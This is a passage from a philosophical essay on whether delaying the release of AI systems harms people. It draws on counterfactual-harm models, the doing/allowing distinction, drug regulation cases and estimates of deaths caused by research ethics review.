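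Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both leave 80 per cent alive. With no treatment as the default, the first does no harm, while the second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the people it kills would have lived without it. To allow for a "harm averse" decision-maker, they subtract λ times the harm from the ordinary value of an outcome.

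If the default is to keep a new tool out of hospitals until somebody has checked it, a regulator that holds the tool is taking the default action. The formula then compares an outcome with itself, so the hold harms nobody.

The choice of default can also reverse the decision, even when the patients and the software stay the same. Suppose two weeks of using the tool would spare ten patients a late diagnosis but give six others an unnecessary operation, and that a late diagnosis is as bad as an unnecessary operation. Without harm aversion, release is better by four. If λ is 1 and the default is no tool, the six operations count twice, and release is worse by two. If λ is 1 and the default is to use the tool, the ten late diagnoses count twice, and release is better by fourteen.

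So the default argument shows that delay is harmless only if one already accepts that unchecked products should stay off the market. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), a rival formal account, uses a default level of utility, and whether Robin is harmed when he doesn't get his golf clubs depends on which level one picks. The paper acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree about the right default. If Robin had paid for the clubs, most people would choose the default on which he gets them. The hospital had paid for its tool, which suggests a default on which it gets the tool.

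Later technical work has not settled the choice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour (2025)* keeps a baseline decision and shows how outsiders can use an AI's behaviour to estimate how much harm it expects its decisions to do. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents (2026)* proposes contracts that fix a safe default for each action in advance, so that an AI agent's operator cannot pick a more favourable one after seeing the price. A legislature could do the same for deployment review, but it would still have to decide what the default should be. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning (2026)* uses no privileged default. Its method chooses the action that is better on average and counts as harmed everyone who would have done better under the other one. By that definition, holding a system for review harms the patients who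 would have done better if it had been released, even when the hold is better on average.

Two critical papers raise a more basic doubt. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that minimising this kind of harm can rank the options in a circle when there are more than two. In their invented tuberculosis example, one in six untreated patients dies within a year and the others keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half of patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with a highly drug-resistant infection. Weak antibiotics fully cure one in six and leave the others with a less resistant infection. If the options are compared in pairs by how many patients each would make better or worse off, strong antibiotics are at least as good as no treatment, and weak antibiotics are at least as good as strong ones. Yet no treatment ranks above weak antibiotics, because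 at least two-thirds of patients would do better with it. A regulator comparing a hold, a restricted release and a full release in pairs could also get a circular ranking. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility, which cannot produce one.

The other paper, *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine (2023)*, warns that when the outcome is death, decisions based on counterfactual harm will in general let more people die than decisions based on average results. For example, a harm-averse doctor would still prefer the first of the two treatments above if it saved 78 per cent of patients instead of 80, and two more in every hundred would die. A reviewer who treats non-release as the default and gives extra weight to departures from it runs the same risk.

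### The disease does the harm

The tumour would have grown even if nobody had written software to find it, and it is a criminal who breaks into the rural hospital's computers. In both cases the reviewer at most allows harm, which philosophers distinguish from doing harm. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, deny that this distinction matters in itself. Nearly everyone else in moral philosophy thinks it does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*.

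James Rachels attacked the distinction between killing and letting die in 1975 with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thought that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse. If killings usually seem worse, the reason must be something that usually accompanies them, such as a worse motive.

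Several philosophers doubt that this pair of cases shows that killing is no worse than letting die. Scott Hill points out that Jones could choose between killing and letting die, while Smith could not. He argues that a man who finds his cousin drowning and kills him anyway behaves worse than either. Frances Kamm thinks we could permissibly kill Smith, but not Jones, if that were the only way to bring the boy back. Shelly Kagan objects to generalizing from one pair of cases. A factor can matter in some settings and not in others, so killing may be worse than letting die elsewhere even if Smith and Jones are equally bad.

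Warren Quinn's account of the difference between harming and failing to help is the most useful one for a reviewer. He holds that the right not to be harmed by others is stronger than the right to be helped, so overriding it takes weightier reasons. He treats the question of how bad an unjustified act is as separate. For example, the police can justify entering a home without permission more easily than a neighbour can, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, morally worse. Quinn thinks blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily good reasons can override the right.

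If the two-week hold merely allows the tumour to grow, a reasonable doubt about the tool's accuracy may be enough to justify it, though the same doubt would never justify giving a patient a drug that made her tumour grow for two weeks. But a regulator that holds the tool to protect a local competitor, or because it has neglected the file, does not meet even the lower standard for allowing harm. On Quinn's view, such a delay could be as bad as doing the harm directly.

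The regulator isn't necessarily doing harm just because the woman would have had her diagnosis on 1 March without a regulator. In Kagan's counterexample to that inference, a king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, now king, for food. The new king refuses and the younger brother starves. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and lived, but the new king still only lets him die. It is harder to say whether a government order is more like refusing food or taking it away, and the answer depends on whose help the order stops.

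The distinction between doing and allowing harm can also break ties. Kamm imagines a runaway trolley with five people on the track ahead and five on a side track. A bystander clearly must not turn it, although the number of deaths would be the same. By the same reasoning, a developer who expects equal losses from releasing and from waiting would have to wait, because releasing does harm and waiting allows it. The case of a regulator is much less clear. An agency that approves a faulty tool allows a company and a hospital to misread scans, but doesn't misread any itself. Wrongly approving a tool and wrongly delaying one may then both be cases of allowing harm, and the distinction would give the agency no reason to fear one error more than the other.

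Even where the argument succeeds, it does not show that the patient has merely missed a benefit, because allowing a harm still involves a harm. The distinction between doing and allowing harm can show that the regulator did not do the harm, and that a weaker excuse is enough for allowing it.

### No claim to an unchecked product

Bostrom (2026) examines the timing of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from the standpoint of individuals who will otherwise die. If a slower timetable brought a cure for cancer too late for one of them, she could not sue anyone for the delay, and most people would say that the disease killed her, not whoever slowed the research. Similarly, nobody can sue a scientist who retires a year before he would have found a cure, or an agency that turned down his grant. But a patient can sue the factory whose emissions gave her cancer. The explanation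 seems to be that patients have a right not to be poisoned but no right to the results of other people's work, except perhaps work that the public has already paid for. They have an even weaker claim to a system that nobody has checked.

People who hold this view add that calling a review harmful puts an extra burden on its supporters, and that the review's opponents should first argue that this burden is justified.

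But the law is weak evidence here, because something can harm people without anyone being able to sue over it, as a hurricane does. Courts can also have practical reasons for turning away victims of slow research, such as the difficulty of proving which of them a cure would have reached in time. Perry, whose own account of harm is favorable to the no-harm view, holds that harm and liability can each occur without the other. He thinks a man who honestly but mistakenly sends the Miss America contestant to the wrong city has harmed her without violating any right. Courts may also award compensation for breach of a duty to help, even where the victim is no worse off than before.

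Immerman likewise distinguishes harm from obligation. A parent who throws a stone at a dog to stop it from attacking a toddler does what he ought to do, but still harms the dog. So even if a patient had no claim to the tool, the delay may still have harmed her.

Blame is also a poor guide to whether delay is a harm. People tend to blame whatever is most visible or most clearly at fault, so they are more likely to blame a tumour than a queue at an agency. Whom or what they blame also depends on the case. If a surgeon walked out halfway through an operation, they would blame the surgeon as well as the disease, and the patient could sue.

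Entitlement matters more to whether a delay *wrongs* anyone than to whether it harms them. A patient with no claim to the tool has little ground for complaint if the regulator withholds it for good reasons, however much she loses. The hospital had a contract, so it can at least ask for an explanation.

### Nobody knew that it would help

On 28 February nobody knew that the tool would find the woman's tumour, or even that it was safe. The regulator ordered the hold to find out. Anyone who says the regulator delayed a *beneficial* tool is judging the tool by the results of checks that had not yet taken place.

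*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, applies this to the largest case. It grants that faster medical progress would save many people, so delaying superintelligence would lead to deaths, but only if superintelligence did not kill "exactly the same people". It also argues that ordinary biomedical research and narrower AI tools can continue during a delay, which would reduce the loss. One can doubt the prediction that superintelligence would kill people and still accept that the loss from a delay depends on what the system would have done, which critics of delay can't simply assume.

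That is a fair objection to people who count only the benefits. It is weaker as an argument that delay harms nobody, because whether a patient is worse off depends on how things turned out, not on what the regulator knew.

Delay also causes a loss that doesn't depend on hindsight. Suppose trials in other hospitals suggest that the tool catches six in ten of the tumours that radiologists miss. A woman with such a tumour then loses a 60 per cent chance of an early diagnosis on the day the hold begins, whatever the checks later show. Richens and colleagues' formula can express this loss, since one can average the harm over possible outcomes before anyone acts.

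Whether losing a chance is itself a harm is open to dispute. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou (2024) reports that on the dominant view exposure to a risk of harm is not itself a harm, but argues that exposure to an unwanted risk can be. If Zhou is right, losing a wanted chance of a benefit is plausibly a harm too. If the dominant view is right, only the patients the tool would have helped are worse off, though there may still be many of them.

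Defenders of review should be careful with this argument in any case, because the dangers that justified the hold were no better known on 28 February than the benefits. If unproven benefits don't count, unproven dangers shouldn't either, and the regulator would have had no reason to hold the tool. Reviewers have to take unproven possibilities seriously, including the beneficial ones.

Uncertainty about a system's benefit excuses a reviewer's delay most at the start of a review. If the system is of a wholly new kind and has not been through trials, its expected benefit may be close to zero or even negative, and patients may lose nothing foreseeable by waiting. The excuse weakens as results come in. If the checks end well on 7 March and the approval then waits until the 15th for a signature, everyone involved knows during those eight days what patients are missing.

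## The view that it depends on who causes the delay

When Anthropic holds back a model it built, it declines to help people who could have used it, whereas a government that stops the release blocks help that Anthropic was ready to give. Users may wait just as long and lose just as much in either case, but many philosophers think the government needs a better justification than the company does. In their view, how serious a delay is depends on who caused it and who had a claim to the system.

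The idea comes from cases that are hard to classify as either doing or allowing harm. Someone who removes another person's protection acts, but he never touches the victim, and the danger usually existed already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these "safety net" cases. They are more ordinary than they sound. Jonathan Schaffer has argued that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet by removing a barrier. A regulator that holds back the scan-reading tool also acts without touching the patient, who already had the tumour.

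### The net and the village

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, imagines a person who jumps from the top of a burning building. A firefighter has set up a self-standing net to catch him and has left to do other work. The jumper's enemy takes the net away, and the jumper dies. McMahan says that the enemy does harm. In a second version, the firefighter himself moves the net to catch two people who are jumping from another building. McMahan says that this time the firefighter merely allows the first jumper to die, although losing the net has the same effect on the jumper in both versions.

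In another of McMahan's cases, a man has given his accountant full power of attorney. The man learns that, because of a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away 10 per cent of the man's income to save lives in a poor and remote village. He phones to stop the payment, and villagers who would have lived die as a result. The call may be selfish, but it is hard to describe as killing.

McMahan explains these verdicts by asking who provided the protection, whether it continues without further effort, and whether it is already working. Removing protection counts as merely allowing harm if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either needs more effort from him or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise, removing it counts as doing harm. The man on the phone merely allowed harm because he stopped his own money before it reached the village. The same is true of the firefighter,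 who had provided the net and removed it before it caught anyone. The enemy did harm because he removed protection he had not provided.

Under this rule, whether a shutdown does harm or merely allows it can depend on where the AI system runs. Most commercial models run on the developer's computers and help people only as long as the developer keeps them running, so a company that switches off its own hosted model merely allows whatever harm follows. A hospital that has downloaded an open model can keep using it without the developer, so if the model is already reading scans and the developer disables it remotely, the developer does harm. A government that shuts down a company's model does harm wherever the model runs, because the government did not provide it.

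McMahan adds that people can act for one another or as a team, which is why it makes no difference if a second firefighter moves the net. A government might claim that it and the developer are a team in this sense. This would be believable if the developer had freely agreed to the delay, but much less so if the developer had given in to a threat.

Samuel Rickless thinks that the enemy's malice misleads people about the burning building. He says that a well-meaning passer-by who moved the net from under one jumper to save five others would merely be allowing the one to die, even if someone else had provided the net. Rickless classes all removals of barriers as allowing harm. In his own example, a doctor who has just connected a patient to a respirator disconnects him to save five new arrivals who will die without it. On this view, a government that blocks a release is in the same moral position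 as a developer that holds back its own product, other things being equal.

Rickless argues that a hangman who opens the trapdoor under an innocent man does not merely allow him to die, because the hangman created the danger by moving the lever. Few AI delays are like this, because the danger, such as a tumour or a criminal, already exists. An order to switch off the software steering a car on a motorway would be an exception.

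In an earlier survey, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Fiona Woollard replies to the point about malice with two cases. In both, a man takes a net from under a jumper because he needs it to save his wife, Violet, from another fire. Woollard thinks that if the net is his own, he merely allows the jumper to die and may do so, but if it belongs to the jumper, he does harm and acts wrongly. His motive is the same in both cases, so malice cannot explain the difference.

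However, owning the net does not always excuse removing it. Woollard notes that many people would call it murder if the man removed his own net just to protect its expensive frame from the heat. A company that cut off a hospital's access to its own model during an emergency to save on electricity could expect a similar reaction.

### Neither doing nor allowing

Several philosophers give up trying to sort these cases into two groups. Matthew Hanser proposes a separate category, preventing people from being saved. Much of this category is *preventing rescue*, which means stopping help that was on its way from another source, as the thief did with the stolen medicine. Hanser holds that, other things being equal, preventing someone from being saved is morally equivalent to letting harm happen, but that it is worse if the person who withheld what the victim needed did not own it.

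Hanser's category applies only if the rescue was really coming. A patient who hopes that some company will one day build a scan-reading tool does not lose a rescue when a regulator writes rules for such tools. But if the rescue was coming, it doesn't matter that someone else would otherwise have stopped it, so overlapping reviews don't cause the trouble they caused for the counterfactual account. The regulator that held up the tool prevented the rescue, and it cannot defend itself by pointing to the hospital committee's plan to do the same.

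Hall (2008), in *Doing Harm, Allowing Harm, and Denying Resources*, focuses on who has a right to the thing withheld. He calls withholding it a denial of resources, which he thinks is morally distinct whether or not it also counts as doing or allowing harm. How bad it is to take away a net depends largely on who owns it, whereas property law hardly affects how bad it is to punch someone. Hall adds that people have rights against assault before there is any state, while political society distributes resources and can do so in different ways.

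The closest published parallel to a government blocking a release concerns trade. In *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, Barry and Øverland discuss a rich country that taxes food imports from a poor one, where some people die because they lack the trade that would have lifted them out of poverty. Barry and Øverland reject the claim, made by newspapers and politicians, that such policies kill. They think that doing harm requires both a relevant action and an unbroken causal process from that action to the injury. Pushing a cart downhill into a man meets both conditions, while failing to put a rock in the way of a rolling cart meets neither. Someone who removes a rock that would have stopped the cart has acted, but no unbroken causal process connects her action to the man's injury. Barry and Øverland call this *enabling* harm, and they classify tariffs the same way.

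They consider enabling harm more serious than allowing it but less serious than doing it. In their cases, a runaway cart is about to crush your arm or leg. They think you may protect yourself with a rock even if you could have used it to save a stranger, Sue, from another cart, but you plainly may not take a rock that is already shielding her. Dropping the rock on somebody to save yourself would be worse still. However, they think a government may enable some deaths to prevent many more. Suppose a tariff would reduce deaths from poverty from 10,000 to none in one country but raise them from 1,000 to 2,000 in another. They think the government may impose the tariff, although nobody may kill 1,000 people to save 10,000.

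Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, is less certain than Barry and Øverland about Sue's rock. She also argues that they overlook ownership. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car will stop it. Bob has a snake bite and will die unless he drives the car to hospital at once. Woollard thinks Bob may take the car if he owns it, even though Victor will die, but not if Victor owns it. Barry and Øverland's two tests give the same result whoever owns the car.

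Ordinary judgments do not firmly support either side. Woollard reports Barry and Øverland's finding that people disagree about whether removing a barrier is doing or allowing harm, and that they are much more likely to call it doing if the person knew what would happen and could easily have refrained. So some of the apparent difference between a company and a government may be a judgment about how reasonable each was.

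### Four delays compared

The table below extends these philosophers' tests to AI review, which none of them discusses. It assumes that the system would have protected some people from serious harm. Most of these accounts don't apply to users who would only have drafted their emails a little faster, because the delay doesn't prevent a rescue in their case.

| Account | Developer's own hold | Government request | Order against a released system | Mandatory approval |
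|---|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan | Allowing harm | Allowing if the developer could refuse, otherwise doing | Doing harm | Doing harm, if a release was coming |
| Hanser | Allowing harm | Allowing if the developer could refuse, otherwise preventing rescue | Preventing rescue with someone else's resource, so worse than allowing | The same, if a release was coming |
| Hall | Denial, usually within the developer's rights | Denial, with the developer's rights under pressure | Denial, judged by who had a right to the system | Denial, but the statute may change who has the right |
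| Barry and Øverland | Allowing harm | Enabling harm, by the government | Enabling harm | Enabling harm |
| Rickless | Allowing harm | Allowing harm | Allowing harm | Allowing harm |

On all the accounts, a developer's decision to hold back its own system is among the easiest delays to justify. Anthropic, for example, took nothing away from the public when it decided against a general release of Mythos Preview. On all but Rickless's account, a government needs a stronger reason to shut down a released system than a developer needs to hold back its own.

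The Fable 5 shutdown doesn't fit that column neatly, because the order covered only foreign nationals but Americans lost the model too. If Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone, the government can hardly deny responsibility for the Americans' loss. If Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, it withdrew its own help, and under McMahan's rule it merely allowed what followed.

The accounts differ most over mandatory approval. Under McMahan's rule, it is as serious as an order against a released system, since the government stops help that it did not provide. Hall's view could make mandatory approval much easier to defend. If political society decides who has which resources, a legislature that requires approval before anyone may sell a frontier model also decides that developers have no right to sell an unapproved one. The June order was not issued under such a statute. A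 legislature can also distribute resources unjustly, so passing a law would not by itself settle what patients are entitled to.

Whether the government is responsible for a delay it requested depends on whether the developer could have refused, and the White House and the analyst Jessica Ji took opposite views of that. If Ji is right that the developer could not have refused, the government prevented whatever rescue the model would have brought, even though it called its demand a "request". If that word did change who was responsible, officials who accept the view that responsibility depends on who causes a delay would have a reason to prefer quiet pressure to a published order, which would be bad for everyone who wants clear rules.

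A contract can put a developer in the same position as the government. The hospital had paid for the scan-reading tool, so if the developer had cancelled delivery on 28 February for its own convenience, it would have been withholding something the hospital had a claim to. By Woollard's reasoning, that is closer to driving off in Victor's car than to driving off in one's own. Her view depends on who has a claim to the system, so a company that has already sold its product cannot appeal to having built it.

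It also matters whether people have relied on a protection. Lippert-Rasmussen (2015), in *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it when people have acted on a reasonable belief that a protection would stay in place or soon arrive. Suppose the hospital had stopped second readings by radiologists because the tool was due on 1 March. The hold would then leave patients with less protection than they had before anyone offered the tool. A long, predictable review does less of this damage than a sudden one, because hospitals can plan around it.

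McMahan himself doubted that such differences could matter much. In a passage quoted on a page called *doing and allowing*, he considers a choice between killing one person and letting two die, and asks whether how someone acts on a single occasion could really matter more than all the extra life lost. Someone who shares his doubt can still use the table to decide whom to blame or who should pay compensation, but would base the length of a review more on the size of the loss than on who caused it.

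### Regulators, makers and consent

Jessica Flanigan, a philosopher who defends a right to self-medication, goes further than anyone in the table. In *Responsibility and Regulation*, a chapter of her 2017 book *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, she argues that officials who bar patients from unapproved drugs kill those who die because they can't get them. She also argues that makers who sell a dangerous drug are not to blame for the deaths of patients who knew and accepted the risk.

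Flanigan supports this with two cases. Patty, Peter and four other patients are dying, and they ask Mark to bring them an experimental drug that is expected to kill one in six users and cure one in six. In the first case, Gloria delays Mark, and all six die of their disease. In the second, Gloria only confirms what Mark has told them about the risks. They take the drug, which kills Patty and cures Peter, and the other four die of their disease. Flanigan says that Gloria kills Peter in the first case and that Mark wrongs nobody in the second. Patients can consent to the risks of a drug, but nobody asks for their consent when a regulation puts them at risk.

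On Flanigan's account, killing is violating someone's right not to be killed, by one's own choice and while able to foresee the result. It does not always require starting a deadly process. A nurse who deliberately stops feeding a helpless patient kills him, and so does a government that seizes the food supply and rations it until people starve. Flanigan thinks regulators also meet this definition. They stop a willing seller from dealing with a willing patient, and when an agency or company announces how many years of life a new drug will save each year, it concedes that patients lost such years while they waited for approval. She concludes that regulators owe apologies and compensation, and that the approval system would be unjust even if it saved more lives than it took.

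If this applies to AI, the regulator that held the scan-reading tool for two weeks killed any patient who died because of the hold, even if its doubts were sensible. If the developer had disclosed everything it knew, it would not have been responsible for a consenting patient's death from a misread scan.

The argument depends heavily on Flanigan's premise that patients have a right to the drug, based on self-preservation, and that this right outweighs the regulator's reasons. In his review of *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, Anomaly calls this difficult to demonstrate because there is so little agreement about where political rights come from. He observes that building codes and traffic laws also lead to some people dying and others living. If everyone has reason to accept such rules in advance, because they benefit most people most of the time, it seems odd to say that the officials who enforce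 them kill. This also partly answers Flanigan's point about consent, since a patient who never agreed to drug approval may still have had good reason to want it before she fell ill.

Barry and Øverland raise another difficulty for claims of this kind, which they say is overlooked by those who call tariffs lethal. People may generally use proportionate force to stop someone from killing, so if tariffs killed the poor, the poor might be entitled to use force against the countries that impose them. The same would seem to follow for drug regulators, and very few people would accept that. Enabling is probably a better description of what Gloria does. She still bears a lot of responsibility, because she knew that Mark was on his way and that the patients had no other hope.

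The six patients also have unusually little to lose. They will all die without the drug, so even Patty loses only the little time she had left. Most people who use an AI system have more to lose. A healthy woman who has a routine scan could lose decades of life if an error leads to the wrong operation, so she has more reason to want someone to check the tool first.

### The Abigail Alliance case

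American courts have considered whether patients have the right that Flanigan describes. Abigail Burroughs was 21 and had head and neck cancer. Her oncologist suggested cetuximab, but it was then available only in trials for colon cancer, which she could not join. She died in 2001, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug for her kind of cancer in 2006. In January 2003, the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, which she and her father had founded, asked the FDA to let terminally ill patients have experimental drugs outside trials. The agency refused, and the Alliance sued.

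The Alliance made a fairly narrow request. It wanted mentally competent, terminally ill adults to have access to drugs that had passed Phase I if they had no approved treatment left and were acting on a doctor's advice. Phase I, the first stage of human testing, usually involves 20 to 80 people and lasts about a year. The Alliance alleged that all three phases and approval together took just under seven years on average. It did not ask the government to pay for or supply anything.

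A district court dismissed the suit in August 2004, holding that the Alliance was seeking "an affirmative right of access to medical treatment" rather than freedom from a government restriction. On 2 May 2006 a D.C. Circuit panel reversed that decision by two votes to one. *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. Von Eschenbach* (2006) reasoned that the government had not blocked access to new drugs for most of American history. It also relied on the Supreme Court's recognition of a right to refuse life-sustaining treatment, and inferred a similar right to seek potentially life-saving treatment without government interference.

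The two courts disagreed about much the same thing as the philosophers. The district judge saw the FDA as declining to give patients something, while the panel's majority saw it as preventing sellers from supplying them. The panel sent the case back for the district court to decide whether the FDA's policy was narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, so its ruling did not itself give patients access to any drug.

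The case never got that far. The FDA asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and in 2007 a divided court overturned the panel's ruling and held that access to experimental drugs was not a fundamental right. According to Flanigan, the court relied in part on the FDA's claim that wider access would undermine clinical trials, since few patients would risk being assigned to standard treatment if they could buy the new drug. She cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's reply that if a trial needs 200 patients and 10,000 want the drug, the needs of the trial cannot justify refusing all 10,000.

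The 2007 decision settled what the American Constitution protects, but not whether the delay harmed or wronged Burroughs. The FDA's argument about trials is also weak when applied to most AI reviews. Officials can test a model's hacking skills without recruiting volunteers, so they don't have to worry that people who can already use the model won't sign up. They want to finish testing before the release because the results may come too late to protect anyone once attackers have the model.

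### People who never agreed to the risk

The main objection to comparing AI systems with drugs is that an AI system can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Burroughs was willing to risk being poisoned by cetuximab, and she would have been the one to suffer. But if a criminal uses a new model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients who suffer may never have heard of the model. Nobody asked for their consent, so the developer cannot use it as an excuse.

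Flanigan accepts the principle behind this objection. Anomaly explains that she supports regulating antibiotics and vaccination because careless use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria and people who refuse vaccines can infect others. He compares such conduct to celebrating New Year's Eve by firing bullets into the air over central London, which nobody has a right to do. So her argument against drug approval does not apply to an AI system that puts outsiders at serious risk, and she could consistently support a review of GPT-5.6's cyber capabilities.

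The scan-reading tool is much more like a drug. If it misses a tumour, the patient suffers, and the hospital can tell her about the risk beforehand and offer her a radiologist instead. Flanigan's argument is strongest here, provided the patient really has that choice. But she also says a customer who accepts the risks of a mountain-biking tour does not accept the risk that the company has neglected its bicycles. Likewise, a patient's consent would not cover faults the developer should have found, and finding such faults is one of the main purposes of a review.

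A developer that releases a model useful to attackers may be enabling harm. Barry and Øverland think the reasons against enabling harm are especially strong when it gives other people the means to hurt someone. They say a person must not hand a loaded gun to someone he has good reason to think will murder with it, even to save his own life. The comparison exaggerates the guilt of a company with millions of customers, which rarely has reason to suspect any one of them. But the comparison does show that having sold only to willing buyers is a weaker defence for a hacking tool than for a cancer drug.

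But people who never consented can also lose from a delay. The rural hospital's patients did not choose to have its security officer wait for GPT-5.6. If an attacker steals their records in the meantime, they are as innocent as the victims of an attack that the model made possible. Lack of consent therefore cannot decide between release and delay. If blocking a release is enabling harm rather than killing, a government may justify it, as with Barry and Øverland's tariff, by showing that it protects considerably more people than it exposes. The government would need evidence about the particular system to show this.

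Volokh's complaint about the 10,000 patients applies here too. If the danger comes from what some users might do to others, the government has a reason to keep the system from those users, but much less reason to keep it from a hospital that wants to find its own weaknesses. The list of approved customers for GPT-5.6 roughly fit this reasoning, although the rural hospital was not on it. The June order against Anthropic is harder to defend this way. Barry and Øverland give governments more latitude when protecting their own people, but an order that sorts users by nationality leaves American criminals free to use the model.

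## What research ethics review has cost in lives

Medical researchers have tried harder than anyone else to count the people who die while a review is going on. In most countries, a committee must approve a study on human beings before it starts. In the United States these committees are called institutional review boards, and Congress wrote them into law in 1974, after the Tuskegee study came to light. Researchers in that study followed Black men with syphilis for 40 years without telling them when a treatment became available, and more than 100 of the men died as a result, according to Undark's *Institutional Ethics Committees Move Too Slowly, Critics Say*. Critics now argue that the boards' delays have killed far more people, and many base this argument on a single trial from the 1980s.

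### A heart attack trial and its consent form

ISIS-2, the Second International Study of Infarct Survival, tested two cheap drugs on people with suspected heart attacks. Streptokinase dissolves blood clots, and aspirin makes new clots less likely. Between March 1985 and December 1987, 417 hospitals in 16 countries enrolled 17,187 patients. Each patient received streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither, at random, with a placebo replacing any drug not given. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported that 13.2 per cent of patients given only placebos died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 8.0 per cent of those given both drugs.

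British hospitals enrolled 6,213 of the patients and American hospitals only 407. Rory Collins, who led the trial from Oxford, blamed the American consent rules. A British doctor could get consent by mentioning that the patient would be taking part in research. An American patient having a heart attack had to sign a form of about 1,750 words covering the risks, the side effects and his rights. According to Undark, about 20,000 Americans were eligible each month and 12 joined.

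The form probably explains much of the American shortfall, but nobody has shown how much. Recruitment also varied widely among other countries, and some of the reasons may have had little to do with forms. Spain enrolled 71 patients, about as few per head as the United States, while Norway enrolled 1,067, roughly twice as many per head as Britain.

### From a slow trial to 6,538 deaths

In 2011 Simon Whitney, a physician and ethicist, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, published a formula for turning a delay like this into a number of deaths:

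deaths = eligible patients per month × fall in the death rate × months of delay × rise in uptake

American hospitals admitted 760,000 heart attack patients in 1987. In the mid-1990s about 31 per cent of such patients were suitable for clot-dissolving drugs, which gives 19,633 a month. Whitney and Schneider estimated that if the United States had enrolled 177 patients a month, as Britain did, instead of 12, the trial would have reached its full size about eight months sooner.

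The last term allows for the fact that doctors take up a new treatment gradually and never give it to everybody. Almost no American heart attack patients got these drugs before the trial, and by 1998 about 76 per cent of suitable patients did, a rise of some 75 points. If the results come out eight months late, the whole of that rise happens eight months late, and the people who lose are those whom doctors would have treated on the earlier timetable. So the calculation is:

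19,633 × 5.6% × 8 × 75% = 6,538

Multiplying those figures gives about 6,597. The difference is due to rounding, because a fall of 5.55 points, which rounds to 5.6, gives 6,538.

The 5.6 figure itself contains a larger error. The trial found that the two drugs together cut the *odds* of death, which are the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors, by 42 per cent. Whitney and Schneider seem to have taken 42 per cent off the death rate instead. The two death rates were 13.2 and 8.0 per cent, and using the difference of 5.2 points lowers the total to about 6,100.

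Whitney and Schneider also gave a range for each uncertain input. The bottom row of the table below shows the formula's results with all of these inputs at their lowest values and with all of them at their highest.

| Input | Lowest | Used | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the death rate (points) | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Delay (months) | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Rise in uptake (points) | 68 | 75 | 79 |
| American deaths | about 3,600 | 6,538 | about 20,500 |

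The length of the delay matters most. Collins cautiously estimated six months, while the 20-month figure assumes that American hospitals could have recruited as many patients per head as British ones.

Even this wide range doesn't account for how much doctors learned from ISIS-2 alone. An earlier trial, GISSI, had already given strong evidence that streptokinase saves lives, and in January 1987, a year before recruitment ended, ISIS-2's monitoring committee reported that the drug worked in patients who got it early. Some of the rise in uptake would therefore have happened without ISIS-2, yet the formula attributes all of it to the trial. But the formula also covers only Americans suitable for clot-dissolving drugs, while nearly anyone with a heart attack can take aspirin, which by itself prevented about 25 deaths for every 1,000 patients. The true figure could be well above or well below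 6,538.

Different estimates can also include the same deaths. In *TPA Foot-Dragging Costs 30 Lives a Day*, Kazman blamed the US drug regulator for heart attack deaths that occurred while it reviewed a rival clot-dissolving drug. Either drug could have saved many of these patients, so adding his total to Whitney and Schneider's would count some deaths twice.

Whitney and Schneider were fairly careful. They called ISIS-2 an unusual trial because few trials show a dramatic fall in deaths from a common illness, and said that delays therefore rarely cause thousands of deaths. They also wanted someone to count the lives that ethics review saves. Later versions of the claim are bolder. Collins originally wrote of "at least a few thousand unnecessary deaths" worldwide, but Undark gives his figure as about 10,000. According to The Incidental Economist's *Should IRBs be dismantled?*, Schneider later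 concluded that American boards cause thousands of deaths every year, but one rare trial can't support an annual figure like that.

### Sixty deaths a year in Australia

For *Adverse effects of a multicentre system for ethics approval*, Christie, Gabriel and Dear (2007) surveyed the 15 centres in an Australian cancer trial. An application to an ethics committee took 12 hours of work on average, and a final reply took 70 days. The researchers considered only 40 per cent of the replies constructive.

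They then extrapolated to all cancers. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by a little over 1 per cent a year, or about 360 fewer deaths. If every improvement arrives two months late, a sixth of a year's gain is missing at any given time, which comes to 60 deaths a year.

This assumes that all the improvement comes from trials and that Australian committees delay all of them. Much of the improvement surely came from earlier detection, less smoking and research in other countries, which no Australian committee could delay. Christie and colleagues put the annual improvement at between 1 and 2 per cent, so by their figures the estimate could be twice as large. The estimate is a guess, but its method improves on the ISIS-2 calculation in one respect, because it uses the average rate of progress, which already includes the trials that found nothing.

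### Hunter's reply

Hunter (2015) gives the fullest answer to these counts in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*. He concedes that evidence that ethics review does any good is weak, so there would be a strong case against it if it did cause thousands of deaths. He applies Whitney and Schneider's arithmetic to the 77 days that an application spent in review on average in New South Wales in 2012, and gets 2,087 deaths. That figure still uses American patient numbers, so it isn't an estimate for Australia. He then argues that the arithmetic is wrong in principle, for three reasons.

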